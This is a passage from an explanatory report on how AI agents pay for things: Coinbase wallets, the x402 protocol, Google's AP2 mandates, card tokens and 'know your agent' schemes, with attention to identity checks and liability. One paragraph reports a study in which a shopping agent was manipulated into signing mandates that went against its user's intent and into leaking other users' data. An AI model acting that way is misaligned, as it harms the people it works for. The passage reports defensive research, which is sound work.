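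Identity checks apply again when money comes from a bank. Coinbase's *Fund Wallet* describes a person paying by card, bank transfer or Apple Pay, or from an existing Coinbase account. Some apps also let US residents buy USDC as guests. According to Coinbase's *Limits Upgrade*, guests can spend up to $500 a week and make 15 purchases in total. If they provide their date of birth and the last four digits of their Social Security number, they can spend up to $2,500 a week with no limit on the number of purchases. A guest who gives no further details could put in at most $7,500, usually with a card from a bank that has already checked the cardholder's identity.

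These limits would not affect the data seller, because its customers would send USDC directly to its wallet from other addresses. Its balance could reach $10,000 without any purchase through Coinbase's on-ramp. The bank and the on-ramp provide some evidence of who an agent's principal is when the agent spends an allowance, but they may provide none when it spends its own earnings.

### Brian Armstrong's argument

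Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote on X on 9 March 2026 that there would "very soon" be more AI agents than humans making transactions. Kennedy (2026), in *When AI agents start making payments*, quotes his reason for expecting them to use crypto: "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet." FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* explains that he was referring to the bank's KYC check.

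Armstrong is right that an agent cannot be a bank's customer and that software can create a wallet without identification, although it would be more accurate to say that an agent controls a wallet than that it owns one.

But he leaves out the agents that already work in their principals' bank accounts. *Bots and bank accounts* (dgwbirch, 2024) raised this objection when Armstrong made a similar argument that year. It pointed to a developer who had connected ChatGPT to his own account through the UK's open banking system, which gives outside software regulated access to bank accounts. The identity check pushes agents towards stablecoins mainly when the principal is hidden, unwilling or missing.

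Armstrong has a better argument for ordinary agents, one that doesn't depend on identity. PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Criticizes Crypto Firms' AI Pivots* reports a July post in which he added that agents cannot wait three days for a bank transfer. Tearsheet's *Stablecoins and wallets are being redesigned* says that agents may make continuous payments of a fraction of a cent, which existing payment systems handle badly. A company with a working bank account could prefer stablecoins for these reasons.

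The March argument also leaves out the people and companies around the wallet. In Coinbase's instructions, a person puts in the money and sets the limits, and Coinbase can block payments. So someone with a bank account is often involved, even though Coinbase does not verify that person when the wallet opens. The argument fits best when the agent controls its own key and earns its own money, but Coinbase does not sell that arrangement.

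Coinbase has a large commercial interest in agents using crypto. It sells wallets for agents, runs an on-ramp that funds them, and created both x402 and the Base blockchain. It pays US developers rewards of 3.60% on the USDC they keep in its non-custodial wallets, which encourages them to hold larger balances. In January 2026, Armstrong opposed a Senate draft of a crypto bill, partly because it would have ended stablecoin rewards. These interests give him a reason to describe the identity check as a problem that only crypto can solve, though they don't make his claim about bank accounts false.

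His forecast about the number of agents is difficult to test because an address looks the same whether a person or a program controls it. BlockEden.xyz's *When Machines Get Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) gives a figure of 49,283 AI agents in mid-February, but these are registrations, not wallets, and the article does not explain how anyone established that they were working agents. Counting wallets would also be unreliable because one group can control a very large number of them. According to FATF, North Korean hackers moved the proceeds of a theft of nearly $1.46 billion in February 2025 through more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets. ASPERN's small count of named agents is sounder because it comes from observed payments, but it is far from complete.

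## x402 and payment from a wallet inside a web request

The data seller's customers need a way to pay its wallet without first opening an account. The most widely used protocol for this is x402, which Coinbase released in May 2025. It adds payment to HTTP, the rules that browsers and other programs follow to request something from a web server. A server answers each request with a numbered status code, such as 404 when it cannot find a page. In the 1990s, the web's designers reserved code 402, "Payment Required", for some form of digital cash (Holbein, 2025, *Activating HTTP 402*), but hardly anyone used it for three decades.

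### One payment of one cent

Suppose another agent wants a single record from the data seller at a price of 0.01 USDC. The worked example in version 2 of the x402 specification has the same price. The payment goes through six steps:

1. The buyer's software requests the record from the data seller's server, as it would request any web page.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the amount, the token, the blockchain, the address to pay and a time limit of 60 seconds. The amount appears as 10000 because USDC's smallest unit is a millionth of a dollar.
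3. The buyer's software writes an authorisation for 0.01 USDC to go from its own address to the data seller's. It signs this with its private key and repeats the request with the signed message attached. Nothing has reached the blockchain yet.
4. The server passes the message to a facilitator, a service that verifies payments and submits them to the blockchain for sellers. The facilitator checks the signature, the buyer's balance, the amount, the time limits and the match with the server's terms. It then simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed.
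5. The server prepares the record and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the USDC contract, pays the network fee and waits for confirmation that the money has moved.
6. The server sends the record, together with a reference to the payment on the blockchain.

According to Holbein, the whole exchange usually takes about two seconds. The buyer needs to hold only USDC because the facilitator pays the network fee.

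An x402 payment is verified and then settled, much as a bank approves a card purchase before the shop collects the money. But *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that no bank guarantees an x402 payment between verification and settlement, and that nobody can reverse it after settlement. A buyer who pays for bad data has to ask the seller for a refund.

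### What the message contains about the payer

The signed message in step 3 has these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| x402Version | The version of the protocol |
| resource | The web address, description and file type of the item on sale (optional) |
| accepted | The seller's terms that the buyer has chosen |
| signature | Proof that the holder of the private key approved the transfer |
| from | The payer's blockchain address |
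| to | The seller's blockchain address |
| value | The amount |
| validAfter, validBefore | The period in which the authorisation works, 65 seconds in the example |
| nonce | A 32-byte number that the token contract accepts only once |
| extensions | Data for additional functions (optional) |

Only the "from" address and the signature concern the payer, and the signature proves only control of that address. On Solana, the other main blockchain for x402, the buyer signs an ordinary token transfer, which also has no place for a name. According to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that supports the protocol, clients need a wallet but no account or credentials. The seller can see which internet address a request came from, but for an agent this will often be the address of a rented machine in a data centre.

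A seller can ask the buyer for more information. The "extensions" field has room for further data, and the specification mentions a login in which the buyer proves control of a wallet address and may get a discount. That login identifies a person only if the seller already knows whose address it is.

The specification also allows payment in ordinary currency, with example codes for American and European bank transfers. A payer who used one of these would already have passed a bank's identity check, but hardly anyone pays this way. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain data company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found that USDC made up 99.6% of the value that known facilitators had settled on three blockchains. Those records would not include a payment made entirely through banks, but nearly all the sellers' listings also ask for USDC.

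### Where somebody could check the payer

Four parties could check a payment: the company that provides the buyer's wallet, the stablecoin's issuer, the facilitator and the seller.

Wallet providers can check or limit a payment before the buyer signs it. Coinbase and Circle screen transfers from their agent wallets. PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* describes an Amazon service that lets developers connect a Coinbase or Stripe wallet and set a spending limit for each session. An agent that holds its own key avoids these controls, and x402 does not require the buyer to disclose which company, if any, provides its wallet.

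Settlement goes through the USDC contract, so if Circle, the issuer, blocks an address, the block applies no matter who submits the payment. The facilitator's simulation should then fail for that address before the server does any work. Like the wallet providers' screening, Circle's block works only against known addresses.

The facilitator receives the details of every payment it handles before the money moves, so it is a convenient place to check who is paying, but the protocol doesn't require this. The specification's verification steps don't cover the payer's identity, and its standard error codes include an empty wallet and an expired authorisation but not a sanctioned address. The *Facilitator* page of x402's official documentation lists the facilitator's responsibilities as verifying payments, settling them and reporting the results.

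Some facilitators add checks. According to Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator*, its facilitator checks payments against the OFAC sanctions list, assesses the risk of the addresses and declines payments it considers too risky. AsterPay, a European competitor, says it screens agents' wallets against American, EU and UN sanctions lists. It also claims that Coinbase's facilitator does no such screening, which contradicts Coinbase's documentation and is a reason to be careful with vendors' comparison tables. Neither company describes asking the payer for a name.

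AsterPay can pay the seller in euros by instant bank transfer, so it is an off-ramp as well as a facilitator. It offers sellers an online business identity check that it says takes less than 30 minutes. A buyer known only by a wallet address can therefore pay in stablecoins, and a verified company can receive euros in its bank account. If the data seller wanted its earnings in euros, its owner would have to go through the business check.

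A seller can operate without a facilitator. The official documentation calls the service "optional but recommended", and the specification allows sellers to verify and settle payments themselves. Fireblocks' *x402 facilitator overview* shows how an operator can install the company's open-source facilitator on its own computers. Coinbase lists screening among the tasks a seller takes on when it handles payments alone, but a seller who wants to stay hidden has little reason to screen well.

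Cost may also push some sellers in this direction. Coinbase charges $0.001 for each blockchain transaction after the first 1,000 in a month, which is a tenth of a one-cent sale. Sellers can spread the fee by collecting thousands of payments in one transaction, but then the blockchain doesn't record each payment separately.

For now, most sellers use facilitators, and a few companies handle most of the traffic. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* that in mid-May Coinbase handled 32.7% of x402 traffic, Dexter 24.7% and PayAI 13.5%. Coinbase says it has processed more than 100 million transactions, which would be about half of the total in Hodge's analysis. Coinbase's screening therefore covers between a third and a half of known x402 payments. Its share of all x402 payments may be lower, because analysts find these payments by looking for known facilitators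 and can easily miss sellers who settle for themselves.

Very small payments are also hard to screen. None of the data seller's one-cent sales, for example, would look important alone. Hodge observes that agents' payments fall below nearly every limit on value and above nearly every limit on number, so controls designed for human customers miss them by either measure.

### Whether a facilitator is a money transmitter

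A facilitator that counts as a money transmitter under US law must register with FinCEN and follow AML rules, and it usually needs state licences too. FinCEN applies the term "money transmitter" to businesses that accept and transmit virtual currency for others. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that US regulation in this area assumes a business has actual or constructive control over other people's money. Constructive control means the power to direct money without physically holding it.

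A basic facilitator has very little control over the buyer's money. The buyer's signature fixes the amount and the recipient, so the facilitator can submit, delay or refuse the payment but cannot send it elsewhere. Ling and colleagues note that on Ethereum-type blockchains the contract accepts a signed authorisation from anyone, so other parties can submit the payment too. Cloudflare and the official x402 documentation stress that facilitators hold no funds. This description is technically accurate, and it benefits the companies behind the protocol because it supports the view that facilitators need no licence.

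Legal writers mostly agree that regulation depends on custody. *Regulating Cryptocurrency Non-Custodial Service Providers Through Bank Secrecy Act*, in the University of Chicago Business Law Review, argues that the main US anti-money-laundering (AML) statute imposes no duties on crypto services that never take custody. Holbein, who writes for the Braumiller Law Group, thinks Coinbase's hosted facilitator looks much like a regulated payment processor, partly because Coinbase already has licences and AML systems. In Holbein's view, an independent facilitator would almost certainly need a licence if it held customers' assets, exchanged crypto for bank money or routed other people's payments as a business. Holbein makes an exception for facilitators that can show they only provide non-custodial software, which could include many of them.

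A company that collects money for sellers may have another way to avoid needing a money transmitter license. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), also a law firm, counts 39 states that exempt an "agent of the payee". The exemption generally requires a written agreement with the seller, and the buyer's debt must end as soon as the agent receives the money. This suits a facilitator that works for ordinary companies, but it would fit badly if the seller were an AI agent with no principal, because software cannot sign the agreement in its own name.

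All of this is lawyers' opinion, and Holbein found no US statute, regulation or formal guidance specific to x402 as of the end of November 2025. Holbein asked Congress to say which facilitators need licences. Participants at the roundtable described in Clifford Chance's notes suggested dividing responsibility by who controls what, for example at the level of the wallet. A facilitator that doesn't control the money would have little responsibility under that approach too.

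If the custody argument is right, a basic facilitator has no AML duty to identify anyone, even though it is well placed to do so. However, sanctions apply to every American company, whether or not it transmits money, which helps explain why Coinbase checks addresses against the OFAC list but does not ask payers for identification.

### What security researchers found

Three research groups tested x402 in 2026. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang ran over 25,000 payment requests in 48 configurations, mostly on private and test blockchains. They also examined four live services and three open-source libraries, and found 11 vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which handle 99% of x402 transactions, against eight security rules without access to their code. All 15 broke at least one rule, and the researchers identified 31 previously unknown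 vulnerabilities. Ling and colleagues set out five conditions that a sound payment should meet, then traced each failure to the specification, a code library or the way a seller had set up its service.

The most common kind of failure lets a buyer receive more than it paid for. Li and colleagues received service 248 times from a single payment on one live service. In their experiments with servers that delivered before payment was final, up to 5.18% of requests ended with the service delivered and the payment undone, even with an honest facilitator. With a dishonest facilitator, this happened every time. Wang and colleagues found similar "free shopping" flaws among the facilitators they tested, as well as rarer flaws that let attackers steal the facilitators' own assets.

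These flaws matter to anyone who treats x402 as a checkpoint, because screening and spending limits apply to payments, not to what the buyer receives. An agent that obtained a one-cent service 248 times under a one-cent limit would have $2.48 worth of service without exceeding the limit. This hardly matters for small amounts of data, but it might for computing power. None of the three studies reports whether facilitators' sanctions screening works, but a facilitator that makes mistakes about whether a buyer has paid is a weak basis for stricter checks.

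Li and colleagues showed the opposite failure on a test network, where a buyer could lose its money and get nothing in return. So a payment on the blockchain is good evidence that money moved between two addresses, but it doesn't prove that the seller delivered anything.

It also does not show what the buyer bought. Ling and colleagues found that the signature covers the seller, the amount, the nonce and the expiry time, but not the item. A seller's software may therefore accept a payment for one item as payment for another at the same price. The researchers attribute this to the specification, which leaves each code library to link the payment to the item. An investigator would need the data seller's server logs to find out what it had sold, and those logs could be wrong even if nobody had falsified them.

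Some sellers charge for AI models by the amount of text the models produce. Ling and colleagues proved that no price based only on visible output can both be fair to honest buyers and protect the seller against buyers who provoke large amounts of hidden reasoning. An agent that does this may receive computing power worth far more than the payment recorded on the blockchain.

Li and colleagues also tested how agents choose sellers from a directory like Coinbase's Bazaar, which lists services that accept x402. A single server designed to attract agents won 71.8% of the choices, and in another test five fake sellers under common control won 60.2%. Somebody reading the payment records could mistake this for genuine demand. An investigator also has less reason to infer from repeated payments that a principal wanted its agent to deal with a particular seller.

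Better practice would prevent many of these failures. Li and colleagues proved that when a server waits for enough confirmations from an honest facilitator before delivering, it goes unpaid only if the blockchain reverses the payment, which is unlikely. All three groups reported their findings to the companies concerned. According to Wang and colleagues, the facilitators responded with mitigations, including changes at Coinbase, so some of the flaws may be gone. The missing link between signature and item will remain until the specification changes or every seller's software checks it.

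### How much of the traffic is real

x402 handles many payments, but their average value is small. According to x402's own announcement of version 2, the protocol processed over 100 million payments within months of its launch. Ling and colleagues put the total at about 130 million in May 2026 and add that monthly traffic had fallen since a peak in late 2025. Hodge counted 198.9 million settlements on Base, Solana and Polygon by early September, worth $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each on average.

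Much of this was not trade. Hodge removed payments from addresses to themselves, bulk payments from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This cut the value by about half, to $25.62 million. The filters are rough, since they would exclude a new business with nine real customers and miss a fraudster with enough addresses, so the artificial share could be larger or smaller than half.

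Telling which of the remaining payers were agents is even harder, because a scheduled script leaves the same record on the blockchain as an agent does. Hodge's broad test counted any payer that made small payments of varying size through a facilitator. The narrow test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the filtered value under the broad test and 0.6% under the narrow one, or roughly $1.9 million and $150,000 over some sixteen months. Hodge admits that both tests may miss agents that repeatedly buy one service at a fixed price.

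Hodge estimates that agents moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month during 2026. Bitquery's figure for August is much higher, at $57,000, probably because the two companies define an agent differently. TRM sells monitoring tools and argues that agent payments need more monitoring, but a low estimate of the market does not help that argument.

The makeup of x402 traffic has changed several times. In late 2025, much of it came from speculation in new tokens. Holbein mentions PING, a token created through x402 that reached a market value of over $80 million. During the first half of 2026, the money flowed mainly through a single payment contract, and payments for AI services returned in the middle of the year. The number of sellers is uncertain. Wang and colleagues cite a count of over 80,000 from the tracking site x402scan, while Ling and colleagues report that the same site tracked 1,853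 servers in mid-May. The larger figure may count blockchain addresses, and one business can have many.

### Who governs the protocol

Coinbase no longer runs x402 alone. Dautner (2026), in *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project*, reports that the x402 Foundation began formal operations in July 2026 under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The x402 Foundation maintains the specification and example software, and its members include Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe. Block, the payments company behind Square, joined in September, according to PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026). PayPal joined on 10 November with a seat on the Governing Board. EconoTimes' *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation* (2026) describes the board's work as marketing, business oversight and budgets, which doesn't obviously include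 deciding what a payment message contains.

The new members could nevertheless change who uses the protocol. FinWave Japan's *デジタルガレージ、AIエージェント決済「x402」の標準化に日本企業で初めて参画* (2026), about the Japanese payments company Digital Garage joining in November, reports that the foundation is developing a standard for payments ranging from credit cards to stablecoins. If agents paid through x402 mainly by card, a bank would know who was behind most payments. Google's AP2 could add evidence of what that person had authorised.

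The foundation has much less influence over stablecoin payments. It could add a compulsory identity field to the next version of x402, but sellers could keep using the current version, which is open source. The USDC contract would still accept valid signatures made under either version, because it checks the authorisation and not the x402 version.

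## Payment mandates and card tokens that tie an agent to an account holder

An AI agent can also pay from an account that a bank has already opened for a customer whose identity it has checked. The protocols for such payments leave that check to the bank and are meant to show that the account holder allowed the agent to make a particular purchase.

### Mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

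Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association that promotes passkeys. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also announced version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while its user is away.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which account. It goes to the credential provider (a service, such as a digital wallet, that keeps the user's payment details), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network.

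Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has not yet found, while a closed one covers a specific basket at a specific price. A user who is present sees the final basket and signs closed mandates. A user who plans to be away signs open mandates containing the agent's public key. The agent later signs the closed mandates with the matching private key and presents both kinds.

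Users give their approval on a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the terms. It must run on ordinary code, not a language model, because AP2 treats every AI agent as a potential attacker.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows either the user or the agent's provider to sign a mandate. The user signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer. The provider can sign once its own app has obtained the user's consent, and the sample mandates in the documentation carry a provider's key. If the provider signs and the user later denies having agreed, the main evidence comes from the provider, whose agent made the purchase.

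The merchant sees the basket and the conditions it needs to check. A card issuer that receives the Payment Mandate sees the amount, the merchant, the card and a hash of the basket, but not the basket itself. The issuer may not be able to tell that an agent was involved. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is still considering a common signal to show when one was.

The Payment Mandate names the merchant but has no field for the payer's name. The issuer knows the payer's name only because the card belongs to a customer whose identity it has already checked.

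### A $200 limit and a $180 flight

Suppose a principal wants to fly to Chicago on Friday for no more than $200 and has a card from a bank that verified their identity. The agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists one airline and three acceptable flights, and the Payment Mandate lets that airline receive up to $200 from the card. The principal reads both on the trusted surface and approves them with a fingerprint. AP2's sample mandates, for a $199 pair of shoes under a $200 cap, expire after an hour.

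While the principal is away, the agent finds a seat on one of the three flights for $180. The airline signs the basket, which commits it to the sale, and the agent signs the two closed mandates. The purchase then goes through these checks:

| Who checks | What must match | The $180 flight | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential provider, sometimes with the card network | The price, merchant and card against the Payment Mandate | Passes, and the provider releases a payment token | A fare of $202 |
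| Airline | The basket and merchant against the Checkout Mandate | Passes | A flight that is not on the list |
| Payment processor | The token against this basket | Passes | A token for another purchase |
| Card issuer | The bank's usual tests for credit, fraud and blocked cards | Passes if the account is in order | A card the principal has reported stolen |

The refusal at $202 mirrors the roundtable's £202 example. According to Clifford Chance's notes, some participants thought merchants would have to decide how far to let agents exceed their mandates. Under AP2 the airline would not normally have that choice, because the credential provider should refuse before the airline receives a token, and the agent would then need a new mandate. The airline also need not learn that the limit was $200. If it knew, it might be tempted to raise the fare.

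The check on goods is less flexible. AP2's standard condition lists item identifiers, so it suits shoes better than "any Friday flight to Chicago". If the principal leaves the condition out, the price limit still applies, but a $180 ticket to Cleveland would pass every check. Developers can write a new condition for routes and dates. A company whose software does not recognise the new condition must treat it as failed, but can ask the principal to come back and approve the purchase directly.

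The $200 cap also does not reliably limit total spending, because a faulty or hijacked agent could sign for a second $180 flight under the same mandate. AP2 instructs the agent's software to prevent this. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject the duplicate, but the specification does not require them to.

A budget condition can cap total spending if someone keeps a running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who allows an agent $300 a month for groceries. A fourth purchase could exceed the limit even though the card credential is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo has proposed a shared service that would let payment companies look up and update the consumer's instructions. Its draft was open for public comment until 30 September 2026.

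AP2's documentation is inconsistent about the units of its price limit, a smaller flaw that could matter more in practice. It defines the limit in cents, so $200 is 20000, but gives 100.50 as an example, which only makes sense in dollars. Software that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what the principal intended.

### Tracing a disputed purchase

If the principal disputes the $180 charge, an investigator has to connect the charge to a basket and the basket to the principal's instructions. AP2 does this with a hash:

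checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(basket signed by the airline)

H is a hash function. The Checkout Mandate contains the hash of the airline's signed basket as checkout_hash, and the Payment Mandate contains the same hash as transaction_id. The investigator recalculates the hash from the signed basket and compares it with both. If anyone had changed the flight or the fare after the agent signed, the values would differ. The investigator also checks that the closed mandates meet the conditions in the open ones, and that the receipts from the airline and the processor refer to the same closed mandates.

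If everything matches, the record shows what the principal or the agent's provider signed, what the airline offered and what was bought with the card. This is much better evidence than an x402 payment leaves, because an x402 signature does not cover the item bought.

The investigator must first obtain the documents. The agent and the airline may have the Checkout Mandate, while the agent and the payment companies may have the Payment Mandate. AP2 has no automatic way to request either, and it does not specify how long companies must keep them. A bank that receives the principal's complaint might therefore begin with an amount, a merchant and a hash it cannot interpret.

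### Tokens from OpenAI, Stripe and Mastercard

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) thirteen days after AP2. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online analysis of AP2, describes ACP as connecting an AI assistant directly to a merchant's checkout and to a single payment system, Stripe's. The merchant receives a Shared Payment Token, which stands in for the user's saved card. Stripe said the token would be valid for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time, and could be revoked early.

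A token for the flight would therefore work only at that airline and only up to the agreed sum. It would also protect the card number, but would not by itself show which flights the principal had been willing to accept.

OpenAI used ACP for Instant Checkout, a pilot that let people buy products inside ChatGPT. According to the Clifford Chance notes, OpenAI had withdrawn it by June 2026. The notes give no reason, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about the token, but it suggests that a well-known assistant and a working payment method were not enough for the service to succeed.

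Mastercard's Agent Pay issues tokens through the card network. According to the website Legal Context Protocol, Mastercard registers each agent and gives it an "agentic token", a substitute for the card number. Merchants can accept the token through their ordinary card payment fields, so they can sell to agents without adopting a new protocol.

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, adds a record of what the cardholder wanted. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), explains in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that it confirms who the cardholder is, captures their instructions and records the agent's dealings with the merchant. Legal Context Protocol adds that the card issuer signs a credential, lasting about a year, that ties the consumer's identity to the card, and that the user signs the instructions. Because the record includes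 the issuer's signature, it is linked more directly to the bank's identity check than an AP2 mandate signed by the agent's provider.

Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, sees the two standards as complementary. AP2 defines and communicates the user's permission, and Verifiable Intent lets merchants and banks prove it. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* labels the specification a draft, version 0.1.

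The arrangements compare as follows, with AP2's stablecoin option as a contrast:

| Arrangement | Who has passed an identity check | Who can stop payments | What limits spending | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 with a card | The cardholder | The user, through the agent's app, or the card issuer | Conditions in the mandates | Depends on card rules and contracts |
| ACP with a Shared Payment Token | The cardholder | The platform that issued the token, or the card issuer | One seller, an amount and a time | Depends on card rules and contracts |
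| Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | The cardholder | The card issuer | The user's signed instructions | Depends on card rules and contracts |
| AP2 with x402 | Possibly nobody | The wallet provider, if there is one, or the stablecoin's issuer | Conditions in the mandates and any wallet limits | Usually the payer, unless the seller agrees to a refund |

Cancelling an AP2 mandate is harder than the table suggests. AP2 recommends short expiry times and asks the agent's provider to let users manage active mandates. But its list of checks for merchants does not include whether the user has cancelled the mandate. A user who no longer trusts the agent would do better to ask the bank to block the card.

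### Who pays for an agent's mistake

AP2 supplies evidence for disputes and leaves the decision to card networks and the law. In the United States, federal law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit does not apply when the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority to do so. This rule was written for people, and it is unclear how a court would apply it to software.

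A valid mandate is strong evidence that the principal authorised the agent. If the agent bought one of the three listed flights for $180, the principal could hardly call the charge unauthorised and would have to rely on the airline's refund policy. If the principal had left out the list and the agent bought the ticket to Cleveland, the mandate would still support the airline, though the principal might have a claim against the agent's provider, depending on their contract. If a $202 charge went through, anyone checking the record could see that the credential provider had approved a payment outside the mandate.

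Fourez says this record gives consumers peace of mind and merchants confidence, though Mastercard has an interest in reassuring both. The record can help a consumer whose agent exceeded its instructions, but it can also count against a consumer who gave careless ones.

The roundtable participants thought liability was relatively clear in consumer purchases with a predefined mandate, and that contracts would settle most liability between businesses. They were less sure that consumers would understand what they had signed, especially if people start instructing agents through open-ended conversation. They also expected lawsuits over agents that run up large bills while legitimately pursuing a user's goal. A price limit in the mandate would prevent some of those cases, but a vague mandate might only prove that the user had agreed to the spending.

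### The bank's identity check behind each payment

When an agent pays by card, a bank has already identified the person or company whose money the agent is spending. The bank can block the card, and investigators can ask the bank for the customer's name. Payment processors also check the merchants they serve, so the merchant's identity is on record too. Undirected agents and hidden principals face the same obstacles as they would with any other bank account. Card-based protocols therefore strengthen the barrier between an agent economy and the human economy by making payments across it traceable.

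Payment mandates and card tokens do not necessarily reduce how much money crosses between agent economies and the wider economy. An account holder who can set a $200 limit and check the record afterwards has more reason to let an agent spend. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, reports that shopping was the most common use of Meta's Muse agent in its first weeks and that purchases averaged over $200. That is more than 750 times the average x402 payment. Even when customers are identified, many agents making the same mistake with their money could disrupt shops and household budgets.

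The protocols also carry over any mistakes in the bank's identity check. A card that a bank issued to a synthetic identity would pass every test in the flight example, because AP2 checks the authority to pay and assumes the account holder is genuine.

The data seller could not spend its $10,000 in stablecoins with a card mandate because it has no card account. Its owner could apply for one, but the bank would then know who the owner was.

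### Stablecoins, manipulated agents and very small payments

AP2 does not require a bank account. Its documentation describes it as independent of the payment method and lists Coinbase as a partner. The documentation also includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402 while the user is away. Ling and colleagues list AP2 among the major systems that have integrated x402, and the notes of the June roundtable mention a demonstration in which an agent used both.

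In such a purchase, the mandate shows that the holder of a key, or an agent's provider, approved certain terms, but the money comes from a wallet address. If the wallet provider asked only for an email address, perhaps no company has verified the payer's identity. AP2 lets merchants choose which credential issuers and agent providers to trust. A merchant could accept only those that identify their users, but AP2 does not require this, so a signed mandate does not by itself show that anyone has passed an identity check.

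The mandates are also voluntary. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which works with AP2, activates them only when both the business and the agent's platform support them. Someone who wants to avoid leaving a record can buy from a seller that doesn't support them.

Even when a bank has identified the principal, the agent may not be doing what that person wants. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent built on AP2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model. Manipulating the agent before the signing stage produced mandates that were cryptographically valid but did not match the user's intent. The agent could also be manipulated into disclosing other users' data. The study predates version 0.2 of AP2, and newer models may be harder to manipulate, but the attack does not require breaking a signature.

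AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent such manipulation, and the protocol relies on the mandate's conditions to limit the damage. In the flight example, a manipulated agent could choose the worst of the three flights. If the principal had set only a price limit, they might lose $200 on something useless. The bank's identity check would not prevent either outcome, because the account holder is genuine, but it would help investigators find the merchant that received the money.

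Cards are also a poor fit for the smallest payments. In the usual card process, a bank first authorises a payment and the merchant collects it later, which Ling and colleagues consider ill-suited to frequent automated purchases. Fees are a simpler obstacle. At 2.9% plus 30 cents, a common rate for online card payments in the United States, the airline would pay $5.52 on the $180 flight, about 3% of the price, while the data seller would pay about 30 cents on a one-cent sale.

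Sellers can reduce card fees by adding up many purchases and charging the card once. On a $20 bill for 2,000 records, the fee would be 88 cents, or 4.4%, and the buyer would still have an identified card account. But the buyer would have to open an account with the seller and either pay in advance or buy on credit. This is reasonable for an agent that uses the same data service every day. For an agent that buys one record from a seller it won't use again, a stablecoin payment is cheaper and needs no account.

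## "Know your agent" schemes: what they verify and what they miss

A seller that receives a stablecoin payment from an unfamiliar agent learns little beyond the agent's wallet address. "Know your agent" (KYA) schemes give sellers and banks more information by verifying the agent's identity, its principal and its authority to act. This verification is usually separate from the payment, so one scheme could cover both agents that pay by card and agents that pay in stablecoins.

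### Four questions about an agent

In *‘Know your agent’*, Gordon (2026) reports that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, described the problem at a conference in September as three questions: who is the agent, who does it belong to and who authorised it? A seller might also ask how the agent has behaved. Most schemes check only some of these things.

Most schemes rely on a key to identify the software making a request. The seller verifies that the request came from somebody who holds a particular agent's private key, but this doesn't show which program sent it. If a developer replaced the language model behind the agent, or an attacker manipulated its instructions, the signatures would still match.

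An investigator following stolen money needs to know the agent's principal. A merchant worried about a disputed order may care more about the agent's authority, which payment mandates record. The roundtable participants in Clifford Chance's notes similarly thought that tracing payments to a responsible party, for anti-money-laundering purposes, needed a different technical solution from helping a merchant decide whether to trust an agent at the moment of sale.

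A good answer to one question is weak evidence of a good answer to the others. The data seller may have served thousands of customers honestly while its owner stayed hidden, and a well-known company may deploy an agent that nobody has tested.

### From research papers to commercial products

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the system could look up its safety certifications, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an incident. They thought identifiers would be most worthwhile where AI systems make financial transactions or contact real people. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and other colleagues treated linking an agent to a legal person and certifying its behaviour as separate problems.

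In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues extended OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with" buttons on websites, to cover delegation to AI agents. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation token, links them and specifies what the agent may do for the user. A website that receives all three can check whom the agent works for without treating the agent as a legal person.

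Commercial versions followed within months. Skyfire, a US start-up that sells payment services for agents, published its KYAPay protocol in mid-2025. A group of Ethereum developers proposed a public registry, ERC-8004, in August, and Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October. The three designs differ most in who vouches for the agent.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Many online shops block automated visitors, because programs that test stolen cards or copy whole catalogues behave much like shopping agents. The Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP), which Visa developed with Cloudflare, gives approved agents a way to identify themselves:

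1. Visa approves an agent and lists its public key in a directory.
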